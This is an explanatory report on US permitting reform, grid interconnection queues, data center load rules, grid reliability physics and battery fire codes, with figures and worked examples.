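The recent fall in review times gives some support to the defenders. The median dropped from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 in 2024, while opponents of most projects still had up to six years to sue. Fear of lawsuits probably adds pages and some time, but it can't have been holding reviews at their 2019 length, since agencies later worked much faster under the same legal threat. More staff won't remove every delay either. The median gap between the final statement and the decision was 2.8 months, against a legal minimum of 30 days, and CEQ inferred from this that something other than its own rules was slowing decisions after the study was done.

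### The 2023 deadlines and the Seven County ruling

Congress first put deadlines into NEPA itself with the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, which allows one year for an environmental assessment and two for an EIS. It also limits an assessment to 75 pages and an EIS to 150, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project. Appendices don't count, so an agency can meet the limit by moving analysis into them. Since July 2025, developers have been able to halve the deadlines by paying 125% of a review's estimated cost. Arnold & Porter's *Regulatory Fireworks* (2025) noted that the law set no clear penalty for an agency that took the fee and still finished late.

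In May 2025, the Supreme Court narrowed what environmental reviews must cover. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court had thrown out the federal approval, partly because the regulator had not studied the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects and that judges should defer substantially to agencies' choices about how much to study. The ruling weakens one reason for agencies to write reviews defensively, in anticipation of lawsuits. CEQ's data end before the ruling, so it can't explain the faster reviews of 2024.

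In December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act by 221 votes to 196. The bill would have exempted more actions from review and limited who could sue and what a court could order. AP reported that the American Clean Power Association, which represents wind developers, withdrew its support after a late amendment that would have let the Trump administration keep blocking some offshore wind projects. Senate committee leaders introduced a different, much broader bill in September 2026.

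### What the 2026 law changes

That bill became the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026). The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, according to KIOS's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026), and President Trump signed it two days later.

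| | Before | Under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for an EIS | Two years | Two years; an extension needs the developer's approval |
| Deadline for other federal permits after the review | None in NEPA | 90 days, or 120 for agencies that took no part in the review |
| Time to sue | Up to six years for most claims | 150 days |
| First court | Usually a district court | Court of appeals |
| Remedy for a faulty review | The court could cancel the approval | The agency has up to 180 days to fix the review; the approval stays in force |

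The two-year deadline saves little time for a typical EIS, because the 2024 median was only about two months longer. It matters more for slow reviews, if agencies meet it. Developers can now ask a court to enforce the deadline. Agencies that miss publication deadlines face restrictions on staff travel, among other penalties, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). The two-year period can also now start as soon as an application is complete, so agencies have less opportunity to do the work before the period begins.

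Even if agencies meet every deadline, a project that needs an EIS can wait about 27 months from the start of its review to its last federal permit, and another five months before the deadline to sue passes. Nuclear projects could wait longer, because the 90- and 120-day limits don't apply to their authorizations. The changes to NEPA also don't speed up state air permits like Kilby's.

Some projects will avoid the wait because fewer federal actions now trigger NEPA review. Outside certain transport programs, a federal loan or loan guarantee no longer triggers it by itself. An agency can also rely on a similar state or tribal review instead of writing its own.

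The limits on lawsuits go further than the deadlines. Only people who allege direct harm and raised their objections in detailed comments can bring a NEPA claim. If they win, the developer can keep building while the agency corrects the study, so the project may be finished before the corrected study is. Judges can still halt work at an early stage over a likely breach of another federal law, such as the Endangered Species Act. Cox, Castle & Nicholson expects opponents to turn to those laws, in which case some of the litigation will continue under them.

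BAAJA also stops agencies, with some exceptions, from revoking permits that were in effect on or after November 6, 2026. National Law Review's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA* connects this rule to the federal government's earlier revocations of offshore wind permits. The rule matters to investors because faster reviews are of limited use if the next president can cancel the permits. If an agency revokes a protected permit in bad faith, the developer can recover up to half of its construction costs.

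### Objections from tribes and environmental groups

Tribes objected most to the changes to the National Historic Preservation Act, which requires federal agencies to consult them about harm to historic and sacred places. According to Holland & Knight, agencies under the new law involve tribes only after setting the boundary of the area under review and making initial findings. A tribe that misses a response deadline can no longer have earlier findings reconsidered. Senate negotiators had drafted further changes to address tribes' concerns, but a dispute over which amendments would get a vote kept those changes out of the bill. The negotiators still hoped to attach them to another bill before the end of the year.

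The permitting bill divided environmental groups. The Natural Resources Defense Council backed the parts that would speed up transmission lines, which its executive director put at about a quarter of the bill. KIOS quoted her as saying that the rest rewrote environmental laws more than 55 years old. After the House vote, the group's president called the package a "false choice," according to WBJB's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026). The clean energy industry, fossil fuel companies and labor unions supported the bill, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*.

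Opponents also complained that the public would lose its say. BAAJA does not require agencies to take comments on a draft EIS. It keeps a comment period of up to 75 days at the start, before the agency has written any analysis. Since only people who commented in detail can sue, residents near a project have to work out their objections before they can read the study.

There is no evidence yet of how BAAJA affects review times. CEQ's figures include only finished reviews, so the first statements to appear in them will be ones that agencies started under the old rules. CEQ gave the same warning about the 2023 deadlines and suggested tracking all the reviews that start in a given year, including those still under way.

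### How the European Union sets its deadlines

The European Union's deadlines for renewable energy permits cover the whole process, including any environmental assessment. Under the Renewable Energy Directive, as amended in 2023, member states have two years to decide on an onshore wind or solar farm. The limit is one year inside "acceleration areas," which governments choose and assess for environmental effects before developers apply. Projects there can usually rely on the area's assessment instead of having their own, unless a screening finds that they are likely to cause serious harm that the earlier study did not foresee.

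Governments can exceed these legal time limits. Europe's two-year limit also excludes time spent on lawsuits, so a wind farm can get its permit on time and still spend more than two years in court.

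## Why does connecting to the grid take years?

A power plant with all its permits still can't sell electricity until a grid operator connects it. In 2025 the median American project took well over three years to go from requesting a connection to signing an agreement, according to Berkeley Lab figures reported by the American Public Power Association. Plants that began operating had typically applied more than five years earlier. Some of that time goes into equipment the grid needs to operate safely. Much of the rest comes from how grid operators organize the queue, which regulators can change. Data centers now face long waits too, under rules that regulators are still writing.

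### From request to operation

A developer starts by filing a request that names a site, a size in megawatts and a point on the grid. According to Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025), the grid operator then runs a series of impact studies to find out what new equipment the project needs, and assigns the cost of that equipment. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, does this in three phases. A project that would have little effect on the grid can skip the later phases.

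If the developer accepts the bill, the two sides sign an interconnection agreement. The developer builds the plant while the grid's owner builds the network upgrades, and the plant can run at full power once both are ready.

Developers withdraw more than 40% of projects even after signing a grid connection agreement. These withdrawals help explain why only 13% of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2020 has been completed. About a quarter of the 2,061 GW in the queues at the end of 2025 had a draft or signed agreement.

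### Why the published figures differ

Plants that started operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years for those that started in 2025, according to *Queues Are Healing* (2026) by Interconnection.fyi, a company that tracks the queues. The 2025 figure is consistent with Berkeley Lab's "more than five," and the company supplies the data behind the lab's figures, as its *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* explains. The 4.8 years is shorter than the lab's figure, but it describes a later group of plants. Regional coverage probably also contributes to the difference, since the lab's figure includes only regions with available data.

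The improvement may not last, because six months is a short sample. It is also weak evidence about recent reforms, because a plant that opened in early 2026 after the median wait had applied in about 2021, two years before federal regulators changed the process.

Counts of the queue's size differ more. For the end of 2025, Interconnection.fyi counted about 1,971 GW and the lab counted 2,061 GW. For June 2026, Interconnection.fyi counted 1,919 GW and S&P Global (2026) counted 1,740 GW. Interconnection.fyi's series fell by 3.5% over those six months, but comparing the lab's December figure with S&P Global's June figure would suggest a 16% fall.

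The queue has been shrinking since it peaked at nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023, mostly because developers have withdrawn projects. In 2025 they withdrew 733 GW by Interconnection.fyi's count, while 50 GW began operating.

### Four parts of the wait

| Part of the wait | Could a rule remove it? |
|---|---|
| Backlog of earlier requests | Mostly, if the operator has enough engineers |
| Restudies after other projects withdraw | Partly, by discouraging late withdrawals |
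| Disputes over who pays for upgrades | A rule can settle them, but someone still has to pay |
| Construction of upgrades | No, though a plant may be able to run at reduced output meanwhile |

PJM's backlog is an extreme case of institutional delay. Developers who had applied under its old procedure in 2022 and 2023 had to apply again by April 27, 2026, to enter the new one. By that point, some had waited about four years. PJM then removed 353 projects, with 43 GW of capacity, whose developers had not reapplied.

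Speculative requests add to the backlog. Developers often can't find out what a connection will cost without requesting one, so some file several requests and keep the cheapest. A buyers' group told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, that this inflates the queues and causes long delays when the unwanted projects drop out late. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) records the complaint.

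Disputes over the cost of grid upgrades can end a project. The developer Eolian told FERC that PJM's study of one of its plants had left out demand that planners could reasonably expect nearby. As a result, Eolian said, the study called for excessively expensive upgrades, and the project was canceled even though it could have served that demand. Eolian is an interested party, but its complaint is about a study assumption, which a regulator can change.

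Settling the bill still leaves the upgrades to build, and transformers in particular are slow to arrive.

### From a line to clusters

Until recently, most grid operators studied requests one at a time, in the order they arrived. Suppose a substation has room for 300 MW, and five developers each ask to connect 100 MW. The first three fit. The fourth has to pay $40 million for a new transformer, which also makes room for the fifth. If the second developer withdraws, the fourth no longer needs the transformer but the fifth does, so the operator has to redo both studies.

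FERC's Order 2023, which took effect in most regions in 2024, replaced this serial method with cluster studies. The operator studies all five projects together and divides the cost according to each one's effect on the grid, so each owes $8 million. If one withdraws, the other four still need the transformer and owe $10 million each. That may lead another to withdraw, and the remaining three would then not need the transformer. Clusters don't eliminate restudies, but one restudy covers the whole group.

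The order is also meant to remove weak projects early. Developers have to pay larger deposits, show that they control their land, and pay penalties if they withdraw late. Grid operators that miss study deadlines face fines. The standard timetable allows 45 days for applications, 60 for discussions with developers, 150 for the cluster study, 150 for a restudy and up to 180 for a detailed study of the equipment, or about 19 months in total. If every operator kept to this timetable, the median project would reach its agreement roughly a year and a half sooner than in 2025. The plant would not open sooner, though, if its finish date depended on its turbines or the network upgrades. Some regional operators also follow their own timetables.

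Weak projects seem to be leaving earlier. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 35 months in 2025 and 40 in 2024. PJM's purge can't explain the drop, because the projects it removed had all waited more than two years and would have pushed the median up. In the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid on the central plains, 126 projects left one cluster after their first results came in.

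Interconnection.fyi credits Order 2023 with the earlier withdrawals. But in July 2025 Congress also moved up the end of tax credits for wind and solar power, which gave many developers a separate reason to withdraw. Berkeley Lab thinks it is too early to judge the order's effects. New requests have nearly replaced the withdrawn ones, since developers withdrew 245 GW in the first half of 2026 and requested 224 GW.

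### Texas connects plants first and manages the congestion later

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, connects plants faster through an approach called "connect and manage." ERCOT studies what a plant needs to connect safely at its own location, but does not make the plant wait until the wider network can carry its full output at all times. When lines reach capacity, ERCOT orders plants to produce less, a practice called curtailment.

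The gain can be large. Suppose the wider upgrades would take three more years, and a plant connected without them would lose 15% of its output (both figures are invented). A plant that connects now would produce 2.55 years' worth of electricity over those three years instead of none.

ERCOT signed agreements for more than 30 GW in 2025, a record for Texas. California's grid operator also signed more than 30 GW even though, unlike ERCOT, it studies the wider network, so the volume alone doesn't show that the Texas method is better. Curtailment also affects plants that connected earlier, since a new plant can fill the line they share. The method would be hard to copy in PJM because PJM pays power plants to be available when demand is highest, which a plant stuck behind a full line can't offer.

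Connecting plants early doesn't add transmission capacity, and this is the main limit for a very fast build-out. As more plants share the same lines, each new one adds less usable power, and eventually someone has to build the upgrades.

Some regions under FERC now let generators run at a limited level before grid upgrades are finished. In April 2026, FERC accepted PJM rules that allow this for a new generator serving a customer on its own site, according to National Law Review's *FERC Provides Further Guidance on Co-Located Load Interconnection* (2026). PJM has to study how much output is safe and repeat the study each year.

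### New rules for data centers

PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, including 30 GW from data centers. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority, which do not include ERCOT, to show that their rules for large loads were adequate or propose better ones, as National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) reports. In the PJM order, FERC proposed defining a large load as a new industrial or commercial customer that needs at least 50 MW at one site and connects at high voltage.

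FERC provisionally found that PJM lacked a clear procedure for studying such customers. PJM had until August 17 to respond but could ask for up to 90 more days, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development* (2026).

The order also covers who pays for new lines. If a utility builds lines for a data center that never opens, everyone else pays for them through their rates. Buckeye, an Ohio electricity cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of demand growth in one zone, driven largely by data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. FERC wants whoever buys transmission service for a large load to guarantee a minimum payment even if the load never appears. Negotiating the guarantee takes time, but waiving it would shift the risk to households.

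FERC's other remedy is to let customers connect before the upgrades are done if they agree to interruptions. With ordinary "firm" service, the operator plans the grid to supply the customer at all times. With non-firm service, it can cut the customer off when the grid is short. In December 2025, FERC told PJM to create three new services for data centers that share a site with a power plant:

- An interim non-firm service lasts until the upgrades for firm service are finished.
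- A firm service covers demand only up to a fixed limit. Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) gives the case of a 1,000 MW data center beside a 900 MW generator. It buys 100 MW from the grid, and PJM plans for only those 100 MW.
- A non-firm service with a fixed limit has no end date.

In June FERC provisionally found that flexible data centers without their own power plants should have the same choices. Customers need equipment that reliably keeps them within their limit.

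SPP has gone further and, since June, has been able to supply large loads on a non-firm basis for up to seven years while customers arrange firm service. FERC accepted the time limit as a way to keep customers working toward firm service. SPP also has a separate, faster study for generators that will serve a large load no more than two substations away.

### How much flexible demand could existing grids take?

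Grid operators build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so most of the time there is capacity to spare. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand could use it in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They looked at 22 regions that together cover about 95% of US peak demand. For each one they took past hourly demand, added a constant new load, and cut that load whenever the total would have gone above the region's earlier peak:

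share of energy cut = sum over all hours of max(0, D + L − P) / (L × number of hours)

D is past demand in a given hour, L is the new load, and P is the earlier peak. L was then raised until the share reached a chosen limit.

| Share of its energy the new load gives up each year | New load the grids could take |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 98 GW |
| 1% | 126 GW |

A quarter of one percent equals about 22 hours a year at full power. The cuts would be spread over more hours because most would be partial.

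These totals are optimistic. The calculation leaves out bottlenecks inside each region, so a data center could fit within the regional total and still overload local lines. It is also based on the power plants that met past peaks being available whenever demand is high, although their owners shut them for repairs in milder months. Norris and colleagues partly corrected for this by using separate summer and winter peaks. The spare capacity also isn't always where developers want to build. PJM accounts for only about 18 GW of the 98 GW in the middle row, well short of the 30 GW of data center growth it expects by 2030.

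The result also depends on data centers cutting their demand when told to. An owner with billions of dollars of chips on site may prefer to run diesel generators at those times, which could require an air permit, or may refuse the terms.

### FERC rejects most of PJM's plan

PJM wanted to require flexibility because it is running short of power plants as well as transmission lines. Its July 2026 auction to secure capacity for 2028 and 2029 fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). RTO Insider reported that PJM's board had decided new large loads should bring their own generating capacity or accept cuts on request. PJM's independent market monitor had favored a stricter rule that would keep large loads in a queue until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them.

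On October 9 FERC rejected most of PJM's plan, finding that the rules for curtailing large loads intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM can now require utilities to report their large customers to a registry, but it can't single out data centers to lose power before homes and hospitals. FERC commissioner David Rosner thought that data centers without critical functions should lose power first in an emergency, but that state regulators had to set the order (Fox 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*).

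The services FERC designed are different because customers choose them in exchange for an earlier or cheaper connection. This voluntary approach protects customers from arbitrary cuts but leaves PJM without a region-wide way to require flexibility from data centers that haven't opted in. PJM would have to wait for its states to write compatible rules, which could take longer than a single federal decision.

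PJM also planned to buy the missing capacity through a special auction, with bidding to open on September 30. FERC accepted the plan on September 29 but suspended it until February 28, 2027, mainly because of unresolved questions about how to divide the cost. Plants funded through the auction have until the delivery year that begins in 2032 to start running. The five-month suspension is an institutional delay, but it is short compared with the time those plants may take to build.

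### The Texas pause

Governments can also lengthen the wait. On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's Public Utility Commission to audit every data center seeking a connection, and to let none proceed until the audit was finished, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The same day, ERCOT stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to draw power. It also postponed "Batch Zero," its first study of large loads as a group, as National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports.

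Abbott had to deal with requests from large customers for 474 GW, more than five times the highest demand ERCOT had ever met. The commission's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects with 302 GW of demand from Batch Zero and conditionally put 204 projects with 66 GW in its top tier. Studying the smaller group should be faster and more accurate.

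But much of the audit covered noise, water, tax breaks and ownership, which matter to neighbors and taxpayers but don't affect whether a line overloads. ERCOT could probably have sorted the queue without halting approvals for data centers that were ready to draw power.

Postponing Batch Zero may delay projects by longer than the pause itself. The Batch Zero study would have shown how much power the grid could allocate to each project, which planners need to know to decide which upgrades to build. If the postponement pushes back equipment orders, developers will also wait longer for delivery. State officials warned that the pause could affect ERCOT's long-term demand forecast and reliability assessment (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

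At first, developers could avoid the pause by generating all their own power or building in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's grid, as National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) noted. The September freeze on environmental permits then blocked both options for projects that still needed a state permit.

The permits resumed in November, but the grid pause had apparently not ended. As of November 28, almost four months after it began, National Law Review had found no public notice lifting it. Some news reports suggested otherwise. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reported that ERCOT had completed its audit, but ERCOT had only finished collecting information on community impacts. The commission plans to discuss ERCOT's findings on December 17. Even if the commissioners let connections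 resume that day, developers may have only a few weeks before Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium, takes office in January.

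## Which grid studies and safety codes express physical limits?

Before a new plant or data center connects, engineers check whether it could overheat a line, raise short-circuit current above what the equipment can interrupt, push voltage out of its safe range, or make the grid unstable. These dangers are physical, so waiving the study would not remove them. But engineers also choose what to assume about the weather, which other plants are running, and the margin for error, and those assumptions partly determine how much new equipment a project has to wait for.

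### What a connection study checks

Current heats a line, and a hot line sags toward trees and the ground. Planners calculate the flow on each line with everything working, then again with each element out of service in turn, because the power on a failed line immediately shifts to the others. This is the N-1 test, where N is the number of elements on the grid.

Short circuits, which engineers call faults, draw many times the normal current until circuit breakers cut it off. Each breaker has a maximum current it can interrupt. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) includes preliminary findings by the utility Dominion on a fault in Northern Virginia that drew 28,800 amperes. Breakers stopped it in two to three cycles, or at most a twentieth of a second. New generators add to fault current. If existing plants could feed 36,000 amperes into a nearby fault and a new plant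 would add 5,000 (invented figures), a breaker rated for 40,000 might fail to interrupt the current, so its owner has to replace it before the plant connects.

Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment raises the voltage nearby when it supplies reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power. Voltage tends to fall on heavily loaded lines and rise on lightly loaded ones.

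The stability check tests whether the grid settles down after a fault. Large generators all spin in step, and a fault makes them swing against one another. If the swings grow, protective devices start disconnecting plants. Solar farms, batteries and data centers connect through power electronics instead. Their behavior in a fault depends heavily on software settings, so engineers can't predict it without knowing those settings.

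### How a plant overloads a line it doesn't touch

Suppose identical lines, each able to carry 200 MW, connect three substations, A, B and C, in a triangle. Power flows to the rest of the grid through C. A plant at A produces 180 MW, and a developer wants to add a 90 MW plant at B.

Power flows along every available path, with more of it on the easier ones. The route from B to C through A is twice as long as the direct line, so it carries one third of the new plant's output and the direct line carries two thirds. The same split applies to the plant at A.

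| Flow in MW | Line A–B | Line A–C | Line B–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new plant | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| With the new plant | 30 | 150 | 120 |
| With the new plant, after line B–C fails | 90 | 270 | 0 |
| With the new plant, after line A–C fails | 180 | 0 | 270 |

With everything working, no line comes near its limit. But if line B–C fails, all 270 MW has to leave through A–C, which can carry only 200. The new plant can therefore overload a line that doesn't touch its own substation. If A–C fails instead, the same 270 MW overloads B–C. The new plant could add no more than 20 MW and still pass the N-1 test.

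The developer could wait for a second line between A and C, or install a control device that shuts the new plant down whenever either line into C fails. A conductor takes minutes to heat up, so the device would have time to work, and the plant could connect at its full 90 MW provided that the rest of the grid could replace the lost power. Neither line can physically carry 270 MW for long, but an extra line between A and C isn't the only way to prevent that overload. A rule that allowed only the extra line would add institutional delay to a real physical problem.

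### Why frequency leaves about a second to act

The American grid runs at 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz (Hz). When a large plant fails, the remaining generators keep supplying the missing power for a moment by giving up some of the energy stored in their spinning parts, and so they slow down. That energy grows with the square of the frequency, which gives the initial rate of fall:

rate of fall = f0 × ΔP / (2E)

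Here f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the power lost and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. If a grid with 100 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 2.75 GW, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, frequency falls at 60 × 2.75 / 200, or about 0.83 Hz per second. At that rate, it would take about 0.85 seconds to fall from 60 Hz to 59.3 Hz, where Texas starts automatically cutting customers off to stop a collapse.

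No human operator can respond in that time, and a waiver would not slow the change in frequency. Engineers could halve the rate by doubling the spinning energy, or cut it to about 0.38 Hz per second with batteries that supplied 1.5 GW almost immediately. A connection study that looks at frequency tests whether the grid has enough spinning energy and fast-responding power.

### The Virginia data centers that dropped off the grid

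The same physics applies in reverse when demand disappears. On the evening of July 10, 2024, a failed lightning arrester caused a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. Automatic equipment then tried several times to restore the line, producing six faults in 82 seconds. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards for the American grid. Its *Incident Review* found that breakers cleared every fault correctly, in 66 milliseconds or less.

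About 1,500 MW of data center demand dropped off the grid anyway. The data centers' own controls, rather than the grid, had switched them to backup power. Many of those controls counted voltage dips. A typical setting moved the site to backup after three dips in a minute and kept it there until someone switched it back by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW dropped off and stayed off for hours. Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz, and voltage peaked at 7% above normal.

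No physical limit required the controls to count to three. The owners had set them to protect their computers, the utility had set its line to reconnect repeatedly, and apparently nobody had studied the two together. NERC (2026) acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted the load losses it was seeing. A mandatory connection study can therefore take a long time and still omit the danger that matters.

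A larger failure followed on July 22, 2026, when a conductor pulled free from its sleeve on another 230-kilovolt line, apparently because someone had tightened the bolts improperly and the joint had overheated. Breakers again worked as designed. Data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power, which raised the grid's voltage, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. PJM put the total at about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of the power its customers were using and its largest such loss ever.

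The grid stayed stable. Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, and PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, well under the 30 that the rules allow. But PJM is part of the eastern grid, which has far more spinning energy than the smaller grid in the frequency example. If that smaller grid lost 3,800 MW of demand, its frequency would initially rise at 1.14 Hz per second, so building data centers quickly would be riskier there unless their controls were less sensitive.

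Data centers have their own reason to be cautious, since an outage can interrupt computing and cooling. But according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, thought they had been too cautious. "They should not disconnect from the grid," he said of a fault that had cleared normally. He compared their settings to those of wind and solar farms, which had caused similar problems earlier.

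### Odessa and the Iberian blackout

On May 9, 2021, a fault at a gas plant near Odessa, Texas, led solar farms across West Texas to cut their output, and the grid lost about 1,300 MW. On June 4, 2022, the grid lost about 2,560 MW after another fault near Odessa, including about 1,700 MW of solar. The second loss was just under the 2,750 MW that Texas planned to withstand. Many of the solar farms could physically have stayed connected, but the settings on their inverters, the devices that convert their output for the grid, shut them off or limited their output. The computer models their owners had supplied often failed to show this.

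FERC ordered NERC in October 2023 to write mandatory standards for such plants. FERC approved one group of these standards in February 2026, according to Texas RE, the body that enforces reliability standards in Texas. That summer, more than five years after the first disturbance, NERC was still working on the final group, which covers planning and operating studies. Writing rules is also slow, and until they exist, developers can connect equipment that passes every required test and still drops offline during a fault.

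On April 28, 2025, voltage problems blacked out nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal, home to more than 50 million people. The Spanish government said soon afterwards that about 15 GW of generation, equal to 60% of the country's demand, had been lost within five seconds. In its final report, published in March 2026, a panel of 49 experts attributed the blackout to several interacting factors rather than a single cause. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, lists among them oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and the disconnection of generators in Spain. Rising voltage triggered protective shutdowns at power plants, which raised the voltage further.

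PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reported that ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not Spain's heavy use of renewable power, which critics had blamed. Spanish rules had limited that control by requiring most wind and solar plants to keep a fixed ratio of reactive to useful power instead of adjusting it as voltage changed. This conventional rule had stopped existing equipment from helping with a physical problem, and Spain's regulator revised it in June 2025, after the blackout.

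The investigators also couldn't fully reconstruct the oscillations in the last minutes because the grid had too few instruments that record its state at precisely matched times, according to Digital Substation. The report's 21 recommendations include adding more of these instruments and improving voltage control.

### New reliability rules for data centers

When the Virginia data centers dropped off the grid in July 2026, no NERC standard applied to them. NERC's alert of May 4, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), had listed seven "essential actions" for grid companies, such as collecting the settings of data centers' backup systems and, where possible, testing new sites with the voltage 10% above and below normal. Companies had to report on their progress but faced no penalty for not taking the actions.

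On July 16, six days before the larger Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to file binding standards by December 31, 2026, and required a plan for the next set by March 1, 2027 (FERC, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The first set passed its final industry ballot by mid-October. It would cover computing sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

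NERC's first standards cover studies, data, communications and the coordination of protective equipment, but they don't set a minimum for ride-through, the ability to stay connected through a brief disturbance. NERC expects to add one in 2027, though regional rules may come sooner. PJM asked FERC on November 16 to approve its own ride-through requirements, and a Texas rule has already been proposed as a model for the national one, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*.

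The rule addresses a physical limit, but its 50 MW threshold is a convention. In May, NERC's working threshold had been 20 MW at 60 kilovolts. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reports that the 2024 losses came from about 60 separate load points, each of which shed between 2 and 85 MW. The average was 25 MW. One site can contain several load points, so the rule would probably cover more of them than the average suggests, but many small data centers with identical settings could still drop off the grid together.

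Some existing sites may also not be covered. The September version of PJM's proposal, *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), would apply to an existing facility when a modification brought it to 50 MW or counted as material. If the final rule is similar, some of the data centers that dropped off in July could keep their old settings for years unless their owners agreed to change them.

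### Weather, worst cases and repeated studies

The 200 MW limit in the triangle example looks like a physical constant, but it depends on the weather. Suppose its owner calculated it for a 40°C day, with a conductor that may safely reach 100°C. Current produces heat in proportion to its square, and the line sheds heat in proportion to the gap between its own temperature and the air's. Ignoring sunshine and changes in the wind, the limit at air temperature T is then

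limit = 200 MW × √[(100 − T) / (100 − 40)]

Dominion's two highest peaks came at very different temperatures. Its customers drew a record 25,192 MW on July 3, 2026, at 100°F (38°C), and almost exactly as much on February 9, at 13°F (−11°C). The line could carry about 204 MW in the July weather and, without any new construction, a third more in the February weather. That February limit, about 272 MW, was just enough for both plants to run at full output after line B–C failed.

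The correction can also lower the limit. On a 45°C day the safe limit is about 191 MW, so using the fixed figure would be slightly dangerous. If a government ordered utilities to raise their ratings by a third, the new limit would be right in February but would overload lines in July. Adjusting ratings to the measured temperature would give the right limit in both months. Real gains are often smaller than the formula implies, because a switch or transformer at the end of the line may reach its own limit first.

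FERC's Order 881, issued in December 2021, required transmission owners to start using line ratings based on forecast air temperature by July 2025. Owners must calculate these ratings for each hour and use them for transmission service over the next 10 days. For longer periods, the order requires seasonal ratings. The hourly ratings help plants that are already connected, because grid operators can curtail them less often. They help plants still waiting for a study less, because a study of a plant that will run for 30 years can't rely on next week's forecast. But planners could use years of past hourly temperatures to estimate how often a new plant would overload a line.

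They could do the same for the mix of plants running at any moment (the "dispatch"). The triangle study assumed both plants were at full power when B–C failed on a hot day. If the plant at A ran mostly in the evening and the new one were a solar farm, the overload might be possible for only a few hours a year. Building a line for those hours may still be worthwhile, but so might shutting down the solar farm during them, as Texas does under its "connect and manage" system.

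The N-1 test includes a choice about risk, because physics determines what happens after a line fails but not how many failures a grid should survive. A government could connect plants sooner by accepting a lower standard, but this would lead to more blackouts. The Virginia events are a reason to be wary of doing so, because the failure of one line led to the loss of thousands of megawatts of demand. NERC has asked planners to identify such combined losses and include them in their studies, which would make the test stricter and might require more equipment.

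Repeating the calculations also takes time. In November PJM proposed replacing its three full studies of each project with a screening period and one full study, and examining large loads together with new generation, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. PJM expects the whole process to take 12 months, about half the current time. If the shorter process finds the same overloads, much of the time it saves was institutional delay. PJM doesn't expect to take the first applications until late November 2027, so results will come later than that.

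### Which parts of a battery fire code are physical?

Safety codes contain the same mixture. The National Fire Protection Association, a private standards body, publishes NFPA 855, the main American standard for installing stationary batteries. The standard becomes law where states or cities adopt it.

The physical problem is thermal runaway, in which reactions inside an overheated lithium-ion cell can generate heat faster than the cell can lose it, and the cell gives off flammable gas. The heat can set off the next cell, and the gas can explode. In April 2019, gas that had built up in a battery installation in Surprise, Arizona, exploded after firefighters opened the door, injuring several of them. The association published the first edition of its standard later that year.

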